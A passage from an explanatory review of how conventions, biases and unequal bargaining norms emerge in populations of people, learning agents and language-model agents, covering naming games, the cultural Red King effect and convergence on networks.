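*Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives* (Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann, 2026) reports the opposite result from a similar test with language models. The five best-connected of 36 agents preferred red and the other 31 preferred blue. The agents agreed in only 26 of 180 games, and always on blue. However, the test used six older open models, and the minority was smaller than any in the student experiment. Newer models or a larger minority might produce results closer to the students'.

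### Brightness, removal and slow adjustment

A convention can also win for reasons unrelated to what agents prefer. Köster and colleagues took four equal groups and made one berry color brighter than the rest, raising the sum of its red, green and blue values from 200 to 450. Whichever color they brightened won. The agents' networks process images by adding up pixel values, so a bright berry affects them more, although it is worth no more. People also use prominence to coordinate. When the economist Thomas Schelling asked students where they would meet someone in New York if they had not arranged a place, most chose Grand Central Station. Unlike the berry agents, which simply responded more strongly to one color, the students could think about what others would find obvious.

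Being able to remove rivals made it harder for agents to agree, as the runs without the removal beam showed. One possible reason is that agents used the beam to compete for berries. A hit removes its target for 2.5% of an episode, whether or not the target was planting the leading color. The field also became less mixed when agents had no favorite color.

In the experiment that drew players at random for each episode, an average episode would have 10 players who preferred red and 6 who preferred blue. When chance gave another color more supporters, the agents didn't switch to it. For learners of this kind, the mix of preferences over all of training matters more than the mix in any one episode.

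### The influence of stronger language models

All the berry agents had the same kind of network. Language-model agents can also differ in ability, and this seems to affect which convention wins even when no agent has anything to gain from a particular one winning. *Who is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) mixed three models from the same family, such as Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5, in populations of 24, with eight agents per model.

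In their version of the naming game, each model gets its own meaningless five-letter label, and each of its agents starts with that label in all 20 memory slots. The speaker reads its memory and outputs one of the three labels. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest entry, while the speaker's memory stays the same. A trial lasts up to 1,440 interactions.

The prompt offers no reward and doesn't ask the agents to agree. The researchers also varied which model started with which label, so that an appealing label couldn't explain the results.

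Minegishi and colleagues ran 108 trials for each of seven model families. In every family, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest's. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the largest model's label won 78% of trials, compared with the 33% expected by chance. They also ran contests between two models, with 12 agents each, and the larger model usually won. Opus 5 won 39 of 48 trials against Haiku 4.5, and GPT-5 won 32 of 48 against GPT-5 mini.

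Three models of about the same size from different families won 39%, 36% and 25% of trials, which is fairly close to chance. This supports the idea that ability matters more than traits specific to one company's models, though the test included only one such combination.

### How assertiveness works

Minegishi and colleagues explain the stronger models' advantage by how they respond to their own memories. Suppose 60% of an agent's memory is one label and 40% is another. An agent that simply reproduced these proportions would output the first label 60% of the time. The largest Gemma 4 model does so about 77% of the time, according to the researchers' fitted formula, and the smallest about 72%. They call this tendency to exaggerate the majority "assertion strength", or w. For two labels, an agent whose memory contains a share m of one label outputs that label with probability

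m + w × m × (1 − m) × (2m − 1)

If w is 0, the agent reproduces the proportions in its memory. The estimates for three open-weight families rise with model size:

| Family | Largest model | Middle model | Smallest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | 3.44 | 3.19 | 2.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.91 | 1.55 | 0.22 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3.01 | 1.92 | 0.80 |

The formula is only approximate. With w at 3.44, it gives a probability above 1 when a label fills three quarters of the memory.

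Assertion strength matters because an agent can shift the overall mix of labels by exaggerating the majority in its memory. An agent that sends labels in the proportions it remembers leaves the mix unchanged on average. Each agent starts with only its own model's label in memory, so a model with high assertion strength keeps sending that label even after others begin to arrive. A weaker model sends a more varied mixture, so its label becomes less common.

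For the whole population, Minegishi and colleagues write the growth of a label's share x as

growth = x × (w × x − the sum of w × x² over all labels)

where w belongs to the model that started with the label. One unit of time is how long it takes to replace an agent's whole memory. If the three Gemma 4 labels each start with a third of the population's output, the largest model's label initially gains about 4 percentage points per unit of time, the middle one gains 2 and the smallest loses 6. These small differences grow, because a label that becomes more common also spreads faster.

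Minegishi and colleagues suspect that assertion strength comes from in-context learning, the ability to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. Larger models are generally better at this. In line with their explanation, the largest Gemma 4 model won 42% of trials with 6 memory slots and 83% with 20. But they haven't tested the link directly. They also estimated w from the same runs they used it to explain, so the good fit doesn't show that they could predict the winner in advance.

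The equation also does poorly in the 7–9% of trials that the smallest model wins. Once a small model's label fills most of a large model's memory, the large model exaggerates that label too, but the equation assumes that a label always spreads with the strength of the model that started with it. When the researchers changed the equation to allow for this, it described these trials better but no longer predicted which label would win.

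### Numbers, intensity and assertiveness compared

A group's size, the intensity of its preference and its assertiveness all affect which convention wins. A large group makes its preferred convention common from the start. A group with an intense preference is harder to win over, which can lead others to adopt its convention but can also lead to a split or to no agreement. Assertiveness affects what other agents hear, and can influence which convention wins even when the assertive agents have no preference.

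No experiment described here varied all three. Minegishi and colleagues always used equal numbers of each model, but their equation gives a rough idea of how assertiveness might trade off against numbers. With two labels, the stronger model's label grows if its starting share is more than w₂ / (w₁ + w₂), where w₁ belongs to the stronger model and w₂ to the weaker. For the largest and smallest Gemma 4 models, this threshold is 42%, or at least 11 of 24 agents. For the largest and smallest Qwen 3.5 models, it is 7%, or at least 2 agents. The real thresholds are probably higher, because the equation ignores the help strong models give a rival label once they adopt it.

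An assertive agent can still yield, because it favors whichever label is most common in its memory and will drop its own once other labels outnumber it there. A committed agent never changes its label. In the games run by Jones and colleagues, agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol closely followed the majority of their neighbors. They reached agreement in 129 of 180 games, although half preferred one color and half the other. Agents running the older Qwen 2.5 72B were more stubborn. In one set of 30 games, none of them ever left its preferred color, so none earned anything.

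*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) also found that newer models yielded more readily. It assigned opposing stances to ten agents and measured how far apart their opinions were at the end. The spread was 0.75 for GPT-4.1, released in 2025, but 0.39 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.18 for Claude Opus 5. A stronger model may therefore prevail when its memory is full of its own label and yield when it mostly sees other agents' views.

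Size may also matter less when agents give reasons. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of models that disagreed about a question, such as whether a sentence was sarcastic. One model saw the other's answer and explanation and then reconsidered its own answer. When the two models came from the same family but differed in size, the larger was not consistently more persuasive. The result depended more on how readily the model reconsidering its answer changed it. Qwen 2.5 72B barely yielded to Llama 3.3 70B on sarcasm, with an influence score of 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers removed Qwen's own first answer from the prompt, the score rose to 0.76. Llama's score hardly changed in the same test, so a record of past choices strengthens some models' resistance to influence much more than others'.

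In the experiment by Kearns and colleagues, students who spent more time on their favorite color while most of their neighbors chose the other one tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.43). The correlation was stronger for holding out in the first nine seconds (0.55). But even the highest earner often gave in, accepting the other color in 27 of the 55 games that ended in agreement.

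## How do unequal bargaining conventions arise between groups?

The groups described so far wanted different things, but inequality can also arise between groups whose members all want as much as possible of something they have to share, such as money or free time. If agents can see which group a partner belongs to, they may settle on a convention that regularly gives one group the larger share.

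### The Nash demand game

In the Nash demand game, two players divide a resource, and each demands an amount without knowing the other's demand. If the resource covers both demands, both players get what they asked for. Otherwise, neither gets anything. Bruner (2017), in *Minority (dis)advantage in population games*, uses a small version with 10 units to divide and three possible demands:

| | Player 2 demands 4 | Player 2 demands 5 | Player 2 demands 6 |
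|---|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 demands 4** | 4, 4 | 4, 5 | 4, 6 |
| **Player 1 demands 5** | 5, 4 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| **Player 1 demands 6** | 6, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Both players demanding 5 is an equilibrium, because a player who switched to 6 would get nothing and one who switched to 4 would get only 4. One player demanding 6 and the other 4 is also an equilibrium, because the player demanding 4 would get nothing by asking for more, and the player demanding 6 would get less by asking for less.

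A population without group labels has trouble using the unequal equilibria, because two strangers can't tell which of them should demand 6. They can all demand 5, which is stable. Bruner describes one other stable outcome, in which a third of the agents demand 6 and the rest demand 4. Those who demand 6 succeed two times in three, so they average 4, the same as those who demand 4. An agent who demanded 5 would average only 3.33. The mix leaves all agents equally well off on average, but it is wasteful because everyone could be getting 5.

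### How labels make lasting inequality possible

Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, give their agents a visible tag, dark or light, that has nothing to do with ability or preferences. Each agent demands 30, 50 or 70 percent of the resource. It remembers what its recent partners demanded and assumes that the next partner will behave like them. It usually makes the demand that would then earn the most, but occasionally picks one at random. It keeps separate records for dark and light partners, so it can treat the two groups differently.

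Two strangers can use a visible tag, such as color, to settle who should ask for more. Suppose that, by chance, some light agents meet several dark agents who demand 70. Once more than 40% of the dark partners a light agent remembers have demanded 70, it does better by asking dark partners for 30 than for 50. Dark agents then find that light partners ask for 30, so 70 becomes their best demand. From then on, each group behaves as the other expects. No agent can gain by breaking the pattern alone, even though the two groups are identical apart from their color.

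In runs with 50 agents of each color, the outcome depended on the starting conditions. One run came close to an equal split everywhere. In another, after 225 periods, agents shared equally with their own color, but dark agents took 70 when they met light ones. In a third, dark agents dominated light ones in the same way, but light agents had not settled on an equal split among themselves.

In theory, the equal split has an advantage in the very long run, provided that memories are long enough, the population is large relative to memory length and random demands are rare. But Axtell and colleagues found that 10 agents without tags, each remembering 13 encounters, took more than 100,000 periods on average to move from the wasteful mix of high and low demands to an equal split. The time grew exponentially with memory length and population size. The researchers didn't try to measure how long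 populations took to escape from class divisions because escapes were so rare.

### Why a minority tends to settle for less

When two groups are the same size, chance decides which one comes out ahead. Bruner showed that a minority is more likely to lose out, and called this the cultural Red King effect. The name comes from biology, where the Red Queen hypothesis holds that a species that evolves quickly has an advantage. Biologists later found that when two species benefit each other, the slower-evolving one can do better because the faster one adapts to it, and they called this the Red King effect. Similarly, a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins because only the other driver can still swerve.

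Minority members learn faster about outsiders because they meet them more often. If 80% of a population belongs to the majority and pairs form at random, 80% of a minority member's partners are outsiders, compared with 20% for a majority member. A minority member's earnings therefore depend four times as much on what it demands from outsiders as a majority member's do.

Bruner models learning with the replicator equation, which describes both natural selection and imitation of successful members of one's own group. In words, a strategy spreads in a group if it earns more than the group's average and declines if it earns less, and the larger the difference, the faster the change. In symbols,

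rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (uᵢ − ū)

where xᵢ is the share of the group that uses strategy i, uᵢ is what that strategy earns on average, and ū is the average for the whole group. Bruner's simulations use a version that moves in steps and multiplies xᵢ by uᵢ / ū each time.

The effect is easiest to see if agents can demand only 4 or 6 from outsiders. Let p be the majority's share of the population, a the share of the minority that demands 4 from the majority, and b the share of the majority that demands 4 from the minority. Demanding 4 always earns 4. For a minority member, demanding 6 pays only when the partner demands 4, so it earns 6b on average. Weighting these earnings by how often each group meets outsiders gives

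rate of change of a = p × a(1 − a)(4 − 6b)

rate of change of b = (1 − p) × b(1 − b)(4 − 6a)

Suppose p is 0.8 and half of each group starts out demanding 4. Demanding 6 earns 3 on average, so demanding 4 is better for both groups. Both a and b rise, but a rises four times as fast. By the time two thirds of the minority demand 4, only about 52% of the majority do. Beyond that point, majority members earn more by demanding 6, so b starts to fall, which makes 4 an even better choice for the minority. In the end, the whole majority demands 6 and the whole minority demands 4.

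If agents can also demand 5, many populations reach an equal split instead. Bruner ran this version from random starting points. With groups of equal size, nearly 60% of runs ended in an equal split, and the two unequal conventions were equally common in the rest. When the minority made up 1% of the population, about 62% of runs ended with the majority demanding 6 and the minority 4. Fewer than 7% ended with the minority demanding 6 and the majority 4.

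The effect persists when agents mostly keep to their own group. Bruner gives the example of a 20% minority in a population where a preference for insiders reduces meetings with outsiders by a fifth. Minority members then meet outsiders 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and majority members 16% of the time (0.8 × 0.2). The ratio is still four to one, so the minority is just as likely to end up with the smaller share, but it loses less because fewer of its encounters are with the majority.

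Agents also have to recognize each other's group reliably. With a 25% minority, the disadvantage remained only if agents read the labels correctly more than 95% of the time. With less reliable labels, nearly all populations reached an equal split.

### Memory, caution and networks

In *The Cultural Red King Effect* (2017, erratum 2019), O'Connor tested whether the effect depends on the replicator equation. Much like those of Axtell and colleagues, O'Connor's agents remember a limited number of encounters with each group and choose the best reply to what they remember. They start with no memories and make their first demands at random. The simulations covered populations of 10, 20 and 100, memories of 2 to 20 encounters, and majorities of up to 90%.

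When the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5 out of 10, a larger majority was more likely to get the larger share, whatever the other settings. In some cases it was almost certain to. When the low demand was 1 or 2, the minority was instead more likely to get the larger share, which is the cultural Red Queen effect.

A simple calculation shows why. Suppose an agent meets a group that chooses evenly among the low demand, 5 and the high demand, which is 10 minus the low one. The agent's average earnings are as follows:

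| Low demand | Earnings from the low demand | Earnings from 5 | Earnings from the high demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.00 | 3.33 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 3.00 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 2.67 |
| 2, with risk-averse agents | 3.30 | 3.58 | 2.20 |

When the low demand is 4, fast learners soon discover that they do better by asking for little. When the low demand is 2, asking for 8 is better than asking for 2, so the faster group is more likely to start making high demands, and the slower group has to adjust. Asking for 5 is better still, so most populations in this version reach an equal split, and the minority's advantage is fairly small.

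The last row of the table shows that risk aversion can undo the reversal. O'Connor made agents risk-averse by valuing x units at 3 × ln(x + 1), so that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Eight units are then worth only twice as much as two, which doesn't make up for the risk of getting nothing, so the minority is again more likely to end up with less. O'Connor also cites survey evidence that people with fewer assets tend to be more risk-averse. If so, a group that is already poor would be the most disadvantaged.

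In-group preference also hurts the minority. O'Connor modeled it by making some agents open with a high demand when they had never met the other group. With a low demand of 3 and a 90% majority, raising the probability of this opening demand from 0 to 1 increased the majority's chance of getting the larger share from 20% to about 85%. Minority members encounter these demands more often and so give in sooner. The effect was similar when agents brought an existing convention favoring the majority into a new setting.

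O'Connor and Hannah Rubin found that the same disadvantage arises for a different reason in networks, where agents play only with their neighbors. Members of the smaller group have more neighbors in the other group on average. Suppose 32 links connect 4 minority agents to 16 majority agents, so each minority agent has eight neighbors in the other group and each majority agent has two. If the neighbors choose evenly among 4, 5 and 6, a majority agent's best reply is 6 when both of its neighbors demand 4, which happens 11% of the time. For a minority agent, 6 is the best reply less than 2% of the time. The best reply is 4 for the minority agent 80% of the time and for the majority agent 56% of the time. O'Connor and Rubin found no reversal in networks with smaller low demands, because the equal split was so common.

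### When being in the minority helps or makes no difference

The minority can have the advantage in other games. Bruner also had two groups play a version of Bach or Stravinsky in which agents could make one choice with insiders and another with outsiders. When one group made up 5% of the population, mixed pairs learned to meet at that group's favorite place in more than 64% of runs. While the majority is still undecided, a minority member usually does best by going to its own favorite, and the majority adjusts later. But *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling* (Amadae and Watts, 2022) found that majorities have the advantage in coercive bargaining when conflict is high.

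The effect also depends on how agents learn. Bruner found that it disappears under myopic best-response dynamics, in which a fixed fraction of each group switches to the best reply to everyone's latest behavior at each step. Because this fraction is the same in both groups, regardless of how often their members meet outsiders or how much they stand to gain, neither group adapts faster and group size gives no advantage. If the same *number* of agents switched in each group, the minority would adapt faster and the effect would return.

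O'Connor's agents also choose best replies, but they know only what has happened to them. A majority agent rarely meets the minority, so its memories of the minority change slowly, and the difference in learning speed reappears. This suggests the effect is more likely among agents that learn from their own encounters than among agents that can observe the whole population.

Differences in memory can have similar consequences. O'Connor describes a model by Young in which the group with the shorter memory tends to get less because its members react more readily to a few unusual demands.

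### A test with people

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, ran 14 sessions with 112 participants. In each session, a computer assigned six people to a majority and two to a minority, without telling them that there were groups. Each session had 100 rounds, and players could ask for 4 or 6 out of 10. The researchers left out 5 because people are strongly drawn to equal splits in the laboratory. Participants played only with members of the other group, so minority members played every round and majority members played about 33 rounds on average.

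At first, the two groups behaved almost identically. In the last 20 rounds, minority members asked for 4 in 69% of their choices and majority members in 50%. The difference of 19 percentage points is about half a standard deviation across sessions. The session averages imply that a minority member earned roughly 3.8 points per encounter and a majority member 4.2.

The evidence for an effect is suggestive but weak. The reported p-value is 0.04, but statistical power was only 0.58, so an experiment like this would miss a real effect of that size about 42% of the time. The minority asked for 4 more often than the majority did in 9 of the 14 sessions, and a fair coin tossed 14 times would land heads at least that often about 21% of the time. The sessions also varied a great deal. In one, the minority asked for 4 every time and the majority only 8% of the time, while in another the majority asked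 for 4 much more often than the minority.

The experiment tests whether unequal exposure can push a minority toward lower demands. It can't show whether people would reach an unequal convention if they could choose an equal split, or how they would behave if they could see group labels. Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, argues more generally that the models aren't strongly supported as accounts of real discrimination, either by experiments or by their resemblance to society. Feiten also argues that the models gain little support from the argument that they show how discrimination could possibly arise. That last objection seems too harsh if the claim is only that inequality doesn't require prejudice, since the models do establish this for simple learners, though not how much real inequality comes from group size.

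### Neural networks that judge by color

A label can also affect whom agents choose to work with. Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues studied this with deep reinforcement learning in *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021). Statistical discrimination means judging individuals by a visible trait that has tended to go along with the quality that matters. In their game, six players, each purple or teal, pair up to row boats across a river and collect apples. A good partner paddles, which moves the boat quickly if both players do it. A bad partner flails, which slows the boat down and takes reward away from a partner who is paddling.

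The researchers first trained a set of bots to paddle or flail, then stopped their learning. A new agent trained with 20 of these bots. Half of the 20 were purple, and half paddled. In the most biased communities, all the paddlers were one color and all the flailers the other. The researchers then tested the agent with unfamiliar bots whose color was unrelated to their behavior. Every player wore a unique badge, so the agent could have learned during the test which individuals paddled.

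Each agent's index score is positive if the agent sorts partners more by color than by behavior. An agent that chose at random would score between −10 and 10, and one that sorted only by color would score between 28 and 48. Some agents had an LSTM, a network component that lets an agent remember earlier events. The averages below include agents from both biased and unbiased communities.

| Agent | Races per episode | Index in first race | Index in last race |
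|---|---|---|---|
| No LSTM | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| No LSTM | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| LSTM | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| LSTM | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Agents with memory relied less on color as an episode went on, but none reliably ignored it after training in a biased community. The index rose roughly in line with the bias of that community. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues had expected it to jump at a threshold instead, because an agent that maximizes its reward should fully exploit any bias it can detect.

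The bots' behavior was fixed, so this experiment shows how a learner picks up an existing link between color and behavior, not how the link forms. Bargaining conventions can create such links. If dark agents always demand 70 from light ones, color predicts behavior, and a newcomer has good reason to learn the stereotype.

### Unequal wages without a minority

Kamp and Fish (2024) show in *Equal Merit Does Not Imply Equality* that equally skilled candidates can get unequal shares even when group size has no effect. In their model of a hiring market, a firm and a candidate take turns proposing how to split the value of a job, and either can leave to look for another match. The two types of candidate differ only in their bargaining strategies. An agent accepts its expected share because refusing would leave it worse off in the next round.

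Many different splits can therefore be equilibria. Suppose the value of the job falls by 10% with each round of delay, the two types of candidate are equally common, and the parameter for the cost of finding a new match is 0.4. Under the paper's formulas, one type can then get 71% of the value in equilibrium while the other gets 8%.

Kamp and Fish also examined whether a learning algorithm could reach such outcomes. Their algorithm chooses the strategy that would have earned the most so far, minus a penalty for distance from a fixed reference point. In their example, a game with two rounds of offers, a firm begins by offering half to each of two candidates. If the candidates can ask for shares in steps of one sixteenth, one ends up with 1/16 and the other with 15/16, only because they started with different strategies. These results depend on how the algorithm breaks ties, and they show that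 unequal outcomes are possible but not how common they would be among real hiring algorithms.

### Language-model agents and group labels

We found no test from 2025 or 2026 in which labeled groups of language-model agents develop a bargaining convention. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes a Nash demand game for 100 tokens, but its description includes no group labels.

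The closest study is *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (Chen, 2026), which put 18 OpenAI and Claude models into small societies with arbitrary group labels such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other. Chen then tested whom each agent favored when it could also keep points for itself. The label alone had a fairly small effect, usually about 2 points out of 10. After the ten rounds, most models favored their own group much more strongly, including strangers with the same label.

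Chen also replaced the real history with invented ones. When agents had seen everyone share equally, they showed little or no favoritism. When they had seen their own group favor the other group, they favored it too. GPT-6 Astra almost always split points equally in the live societies but gave its own group 5.6 points more after an invented history of favoritism. Claude Opus 5.5 gave its own group only 0.8 points more in the same test, although it copied generosity toward the other group. Language models therefore differ in which group patterns they pick up, so a population of Opus 5.5 agents might resist a convention that GPT-6 Astra agents would follow.

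In societies split into groups of 3 and 9 agents running the older GPT-4.1 mini, shared history increased favoritism by 5.8 points for minority members and 4.3 for majority members. This may be because, by design, each minority member receives about nine times as many allocations from outsiders as each majority member. The result doesn't test the Red King effect, because agents in this game can't lose everything by asking for too much and so have no reason to settle for a safe, low demand.

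Voting rules can also determine whether one group loses out. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, had GPT-4.1 play the representatives of three groups, who voted on proposals. Under majority rule, 15 of 24 proposals passed, all at one group's expense. When all three had to agree, only two passed, and both benefited everyone. Later games used Qwen3-Next-80B and required three yes votes. In these games, showing the proposer how many groups would gain from each plan raised the number of mutually beneficial agreements from 6 to 31 out of 60.

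## How do population size and contact patterns affect convergence?

Even agents with no reason to prefer different conventions need time to settle on one. How long they take depends on how many agents there are and who meets whom, and both can also affect which convention they adopt.

Convergence time can be measured by the total number of interactions in the population or by the average number per agent. Each interaction involves two agents, so T interactions among N agents come to an average of 2T/N per agent. Ten thousand interactions give an average of 1,000 per agent in a population of 20, but only two in a population of 10,000.

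### When anyone can meet anyone

In the minimal naming game, agents invent their own words and spend much of their time spreading words that later disappear. Baronchelli and colleagues found in simulations that the total number of interactions before agreement grows roughly as N^1.5, where N is the population size, so the number per agent grows roughly as the square root of N. A population 100 times larger needs about 1,000 times as many interactions in total, or 10 times as many per agent.

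A rough calculation explains the exponent. Early in the game, the agents invent about N/2 different words between them. Suppose each agent has learned k of these words. A hearer then knows the speaker's word with probability 2k/N. A failure adds one word to the hearer's inventory, while a success removes almost all the words that the two agents hold, or about 2k. Inventories stop growing when the gains and losses balance:

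(2k/N) × 2k ≈ 1, so k ≈ ½√N

With 10,000 agents, each agent holds about 50 words at the peak, or about 500,000 in total. The agents pick up these words one failed interaction at a time, so they need at least 500,000 interactions before the number of words starts to fall. Each interaction involves two agents, so this is at least 100 interactions per agent on average.

Agents agree much sooner if they can choose from only two words. The total number of interactions needed then grows roughly as N log N, where N is the number of agents, and the number per agent grows roughly as log N. One word gets a small lead by chance, and the lead then multiplies. The chance lead is proportionally smaller in a larger population, but because it multiplies, it takes only a little longer to reach the same proportion.

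Shoham and Tennenholtz (1997), in *On the Emergence of Social Conventions*, had earlier studied agents that pick whichever action has earned them the most so far. They proved that such agents eventually settle on a convention in a class of games that includes simple coordination, and they derived a limit on how quickly this can happen. A limit exists because random pairing takes about ½ × N × ln N interactions just to include every agent at least once. For 10,000 agents, that is about 46,000 interactions, or 9 per agent.

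### Rival regions and shortcuts

*Topology-Induced Coarsening in Language Games* (Baronchelli, Dall'Asta and colleagues, 2006) describes agents on a ring who can meet only their nearest neighbors. Neighbors soon agree on a word, but agents elsewhere on the ring agree on other words, so the ring divides into regions that each use one word. Nothing changes inside a region, because all the neighbors there already match. Only agents near a border meet anyone who uses a different word, and either word may replace the other, so the borders drift back and forth at random. A region disappears only when its two borders happen to meet.

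A border drifts randomly, so it needs about L² steps to move a distance L. It takes a step only about once every N interactions, because most interactions happen elsewhere. On a ring, the last rival regions cover a large part of the population, so L is comparable to N and agreement takes about N² × N, or N³, interactions. On a square grid, the last regions are about √N agents across, so agreement takes about N × N, or N², interactions.

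A few long-distance links change this. In *Agreement Dynamics on Small-World Networks* (2006), Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues took a ring and redirected a share p of its links to agents chosen at random. Regions still form at first, but once a region has about 1/p members, it probably includes an agent with a long-distance link, who brings in words from far away. Regions reach this size after about N/p² interactions. The population then behaves more as if anyone could meet anyone, and words can pass between rival regions before their borders meet.

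| Who can meet | Total interactions grow as | Interactions per agent grow as | Increase per agent if N grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone | N^1.5 | N^0.5 | 3 times |
| Neighbors on a ring | N³ | N² | 100 times |
| Neighbors on a square grid | N² | N | 10 times |
| Neighbors on a ring, plus shortcuts | about N^1.4 | about N^0.4 | 2.5 times |

Local contact does have one advantage, which is that agents hear few different words and so have little to remember.

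Simulations with reward-driven agents show the same contrast. Kittock's *Emergent Conventions and the Structure of Multi-Agent Systems* (1993) measured how long it took for 90% of agents to choose the same action. For a population of N agents, this time grew roughly as N log N when any two agents could meet, but as N³ when agents met only their neighbors on a ring. Delgado's *Emergence of Social Conventions in Complex Networks* (2002) found that a population with few links per agent on average can converge as fast as a fully connected one if a few agents are hubs with very many links.

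People also find it harder to agree when each person interacts with only a few fixed partners. In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, groups settled on a common name for a face when any player could meet any other, but not when each player had only four fixed partners, whether those partners were nearby or scattered at random. The games were short, so these groups might have agreed if they had played longer.

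### Convergence and collective bias in language models

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) ran experiments with language models, using a standard population of 24 agents and a list of 10 letters. With three of the four models, the agents had settled on a convention by the 15th population round, a unit of time that contains more interactions when there are more agents. Llama 2, the oldest model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents agreed in about as many rounds, so the total number of interactions grew with the population, but the number per agent stayed about the same. Agents also agreed when the list included all 26 letters.

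Populations of every model settled on some letters more often than others, which would not be expected if the letters were equally good. In some cases, the agents' initial preferences explained this. With the whole alphabet available, agents overwhelmingly picked A before they had any experience, and the population settled on A. But Ashery and colleagues also found that populations favored some letters even when agents' first choices showed no preference, which they called collective bias.

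They traced its origin in Llama 3.1 70B, using only the letters Q and M. In 10,000 first choices, the model picked M 50.8% of the time, which is consistent with chance. After a success, it almost always repeated the letter, and after a failure it almost always switched. By the third interaction, however, it no longer treated the two letters alike. The difference was largest after two failures in a row:

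| First failed choice | Second failed choice | Returns to the first letter |
|---|---|---|
| M | Q | 85% of the time |
| Q | M | 45% of the time |

Agents chose M about 56% of the time in that interaction. Later partners were then more likely to offer M, which made M more likely to succeed.

In this case, the collective bias comes from the individual agent's rule. The model treats the two letters alike when its memory is empty but differently after certain experiences. A test of a single agent that also covered those experiences would reveal the bias.

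### Are the models repeating experiments they have read about?

Language models' training data probably includes some of the large literature on the naming game. Barrie and Törnberg objected in 2025 that the models might be reproducing known results. When they asked a model about the prompt, it identified a coordination game, recommended repeating an action after a success, and predicted rapid agreement. They also argued that agreement is trivial if agents stick to the last word that worked.

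Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that recognizing the game doesn't tell an agent which letter to choose. They also asked several models whether the prompt described a game against one player or a whole population, and the answer was always one player. Locking in the first letter that works makes sense in a two-player game, but in a population, different pairs would lock in different letters and never reach a common one. The agents did reach a common letter, so they can't have been rigidly following that strategy. Training on the published literature also can't easily explain why different models favor different letters, or why Llama 3.1 populations sometimes abandoned a convention without any outside pressure.

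These are good arguments against the idea that the models were replaying a known outcome, but they don't show that the models work out how to coordinate from scratch. Repeating a success and switching after a failure may well be habits learned from training data. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that such prior knowledge would not be a problem for their results. They set out to study what happens when many agents with these habits meet.

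A different problem is that agents can agree from the start. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models, each small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten usually formed conventions in populations of 24 agents with 10 names to choose from. Six did so within 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the test could detect a convention. Five of those six had complete records, which show that the agents matched in every one of the first 20 interactions, always on the first name in the list.

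The agents had nothing to negotiate because they all saw the names in the same order. When Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each agent, those five models needed 75 to 129 interactions but still settled on the same names as before. They apparently shared a preference for certain names as well as a tendency to pick the first one. A sixth model, Gemma 2, needed 250 interactions, up from 130. Qwen 2.5 7B reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

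Ashery and colleagues had already shuffled their lists, so list order can't explain their results. But a shared preference for a name can make agreement seem to depend more on social interaction than it does, as their result with the letter A shows.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognized the experiment, and their answers didn't predict how they behaved. Another check rewarded agents for mismatching instead of matching. The agents still formed conventions, which Bin Tareaf counts in the benchmark's favor. It could equally be a bad sign, since agents that keep agreeing when they lose points for it aren't responding to the incentive.

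Small changes to the prompt could also matter more than the rules of the game. When the prompt presented the agent's character description as a table instead of a sentence, the share of Phi-3 populations that formed a convention fell from 90% to zero. Llama 3.1 8B populations never formed one in the standard version, but always did when the prompt described the agents as self-interested. Larger models may be less sensitive to such changes, but this benchmark didn't test any of the leading ones.

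### Simulating thousands of agents from one model

Running a language model for every choice takes too much computation when the population is very large. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) instead recorded in advance how a model responds to every possible memory.

With two words and a memory of five encounters, the number of possible memories is manageable. Each encounter has four possible combinations of the agent's word and its partner's, so there are 4⁵, or 1,024, full memories. Adding the shorter ones, including the empty memory, gives 1,365. For each of these, the researchers gave the model the usual prompt and read off the scores it assigned to the two allowed words before producing its answer. They converted the scores to probabilities:

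probability of word 1 = e^(w₁/T) / (e^(w₁/T) + e^(w₂/T))

Here w₁ and w₂ are the scores, and T is the temperature, a setting that makes choices more random as it increases. The researchers call the full table of probabilities the model's policy. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table and draws a word at random using the probabilities listed for that memory.

The simulated agents closely matched live ones. In their 2025 preprint, Flint and colleagues compared the table with 1,000 live answers from Phi-4 for each of 64 memories. The two differed significantly at the 5% level for four of the memories, about as many as chance alone would produce. But with this prompt, the model answers first and explains afterward, so the table doesn't show how a model would choose if it reasoned first.

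The study used GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, Phi-4 and QwQ-32B, all from 2024 or early 2025. Each population contained copies of one model, and any agent could interact with any other. The eleven word pairs, such as "her" and "his", came from a dataset for measuring stereotypes.

### Biases that grow, appear or reverse

Flint and colleagues compared each model's first choice with the word that populations of 24 agents settled on, in 1,000 runs per pair. They found three patterns in both Llama and GPT-4o:

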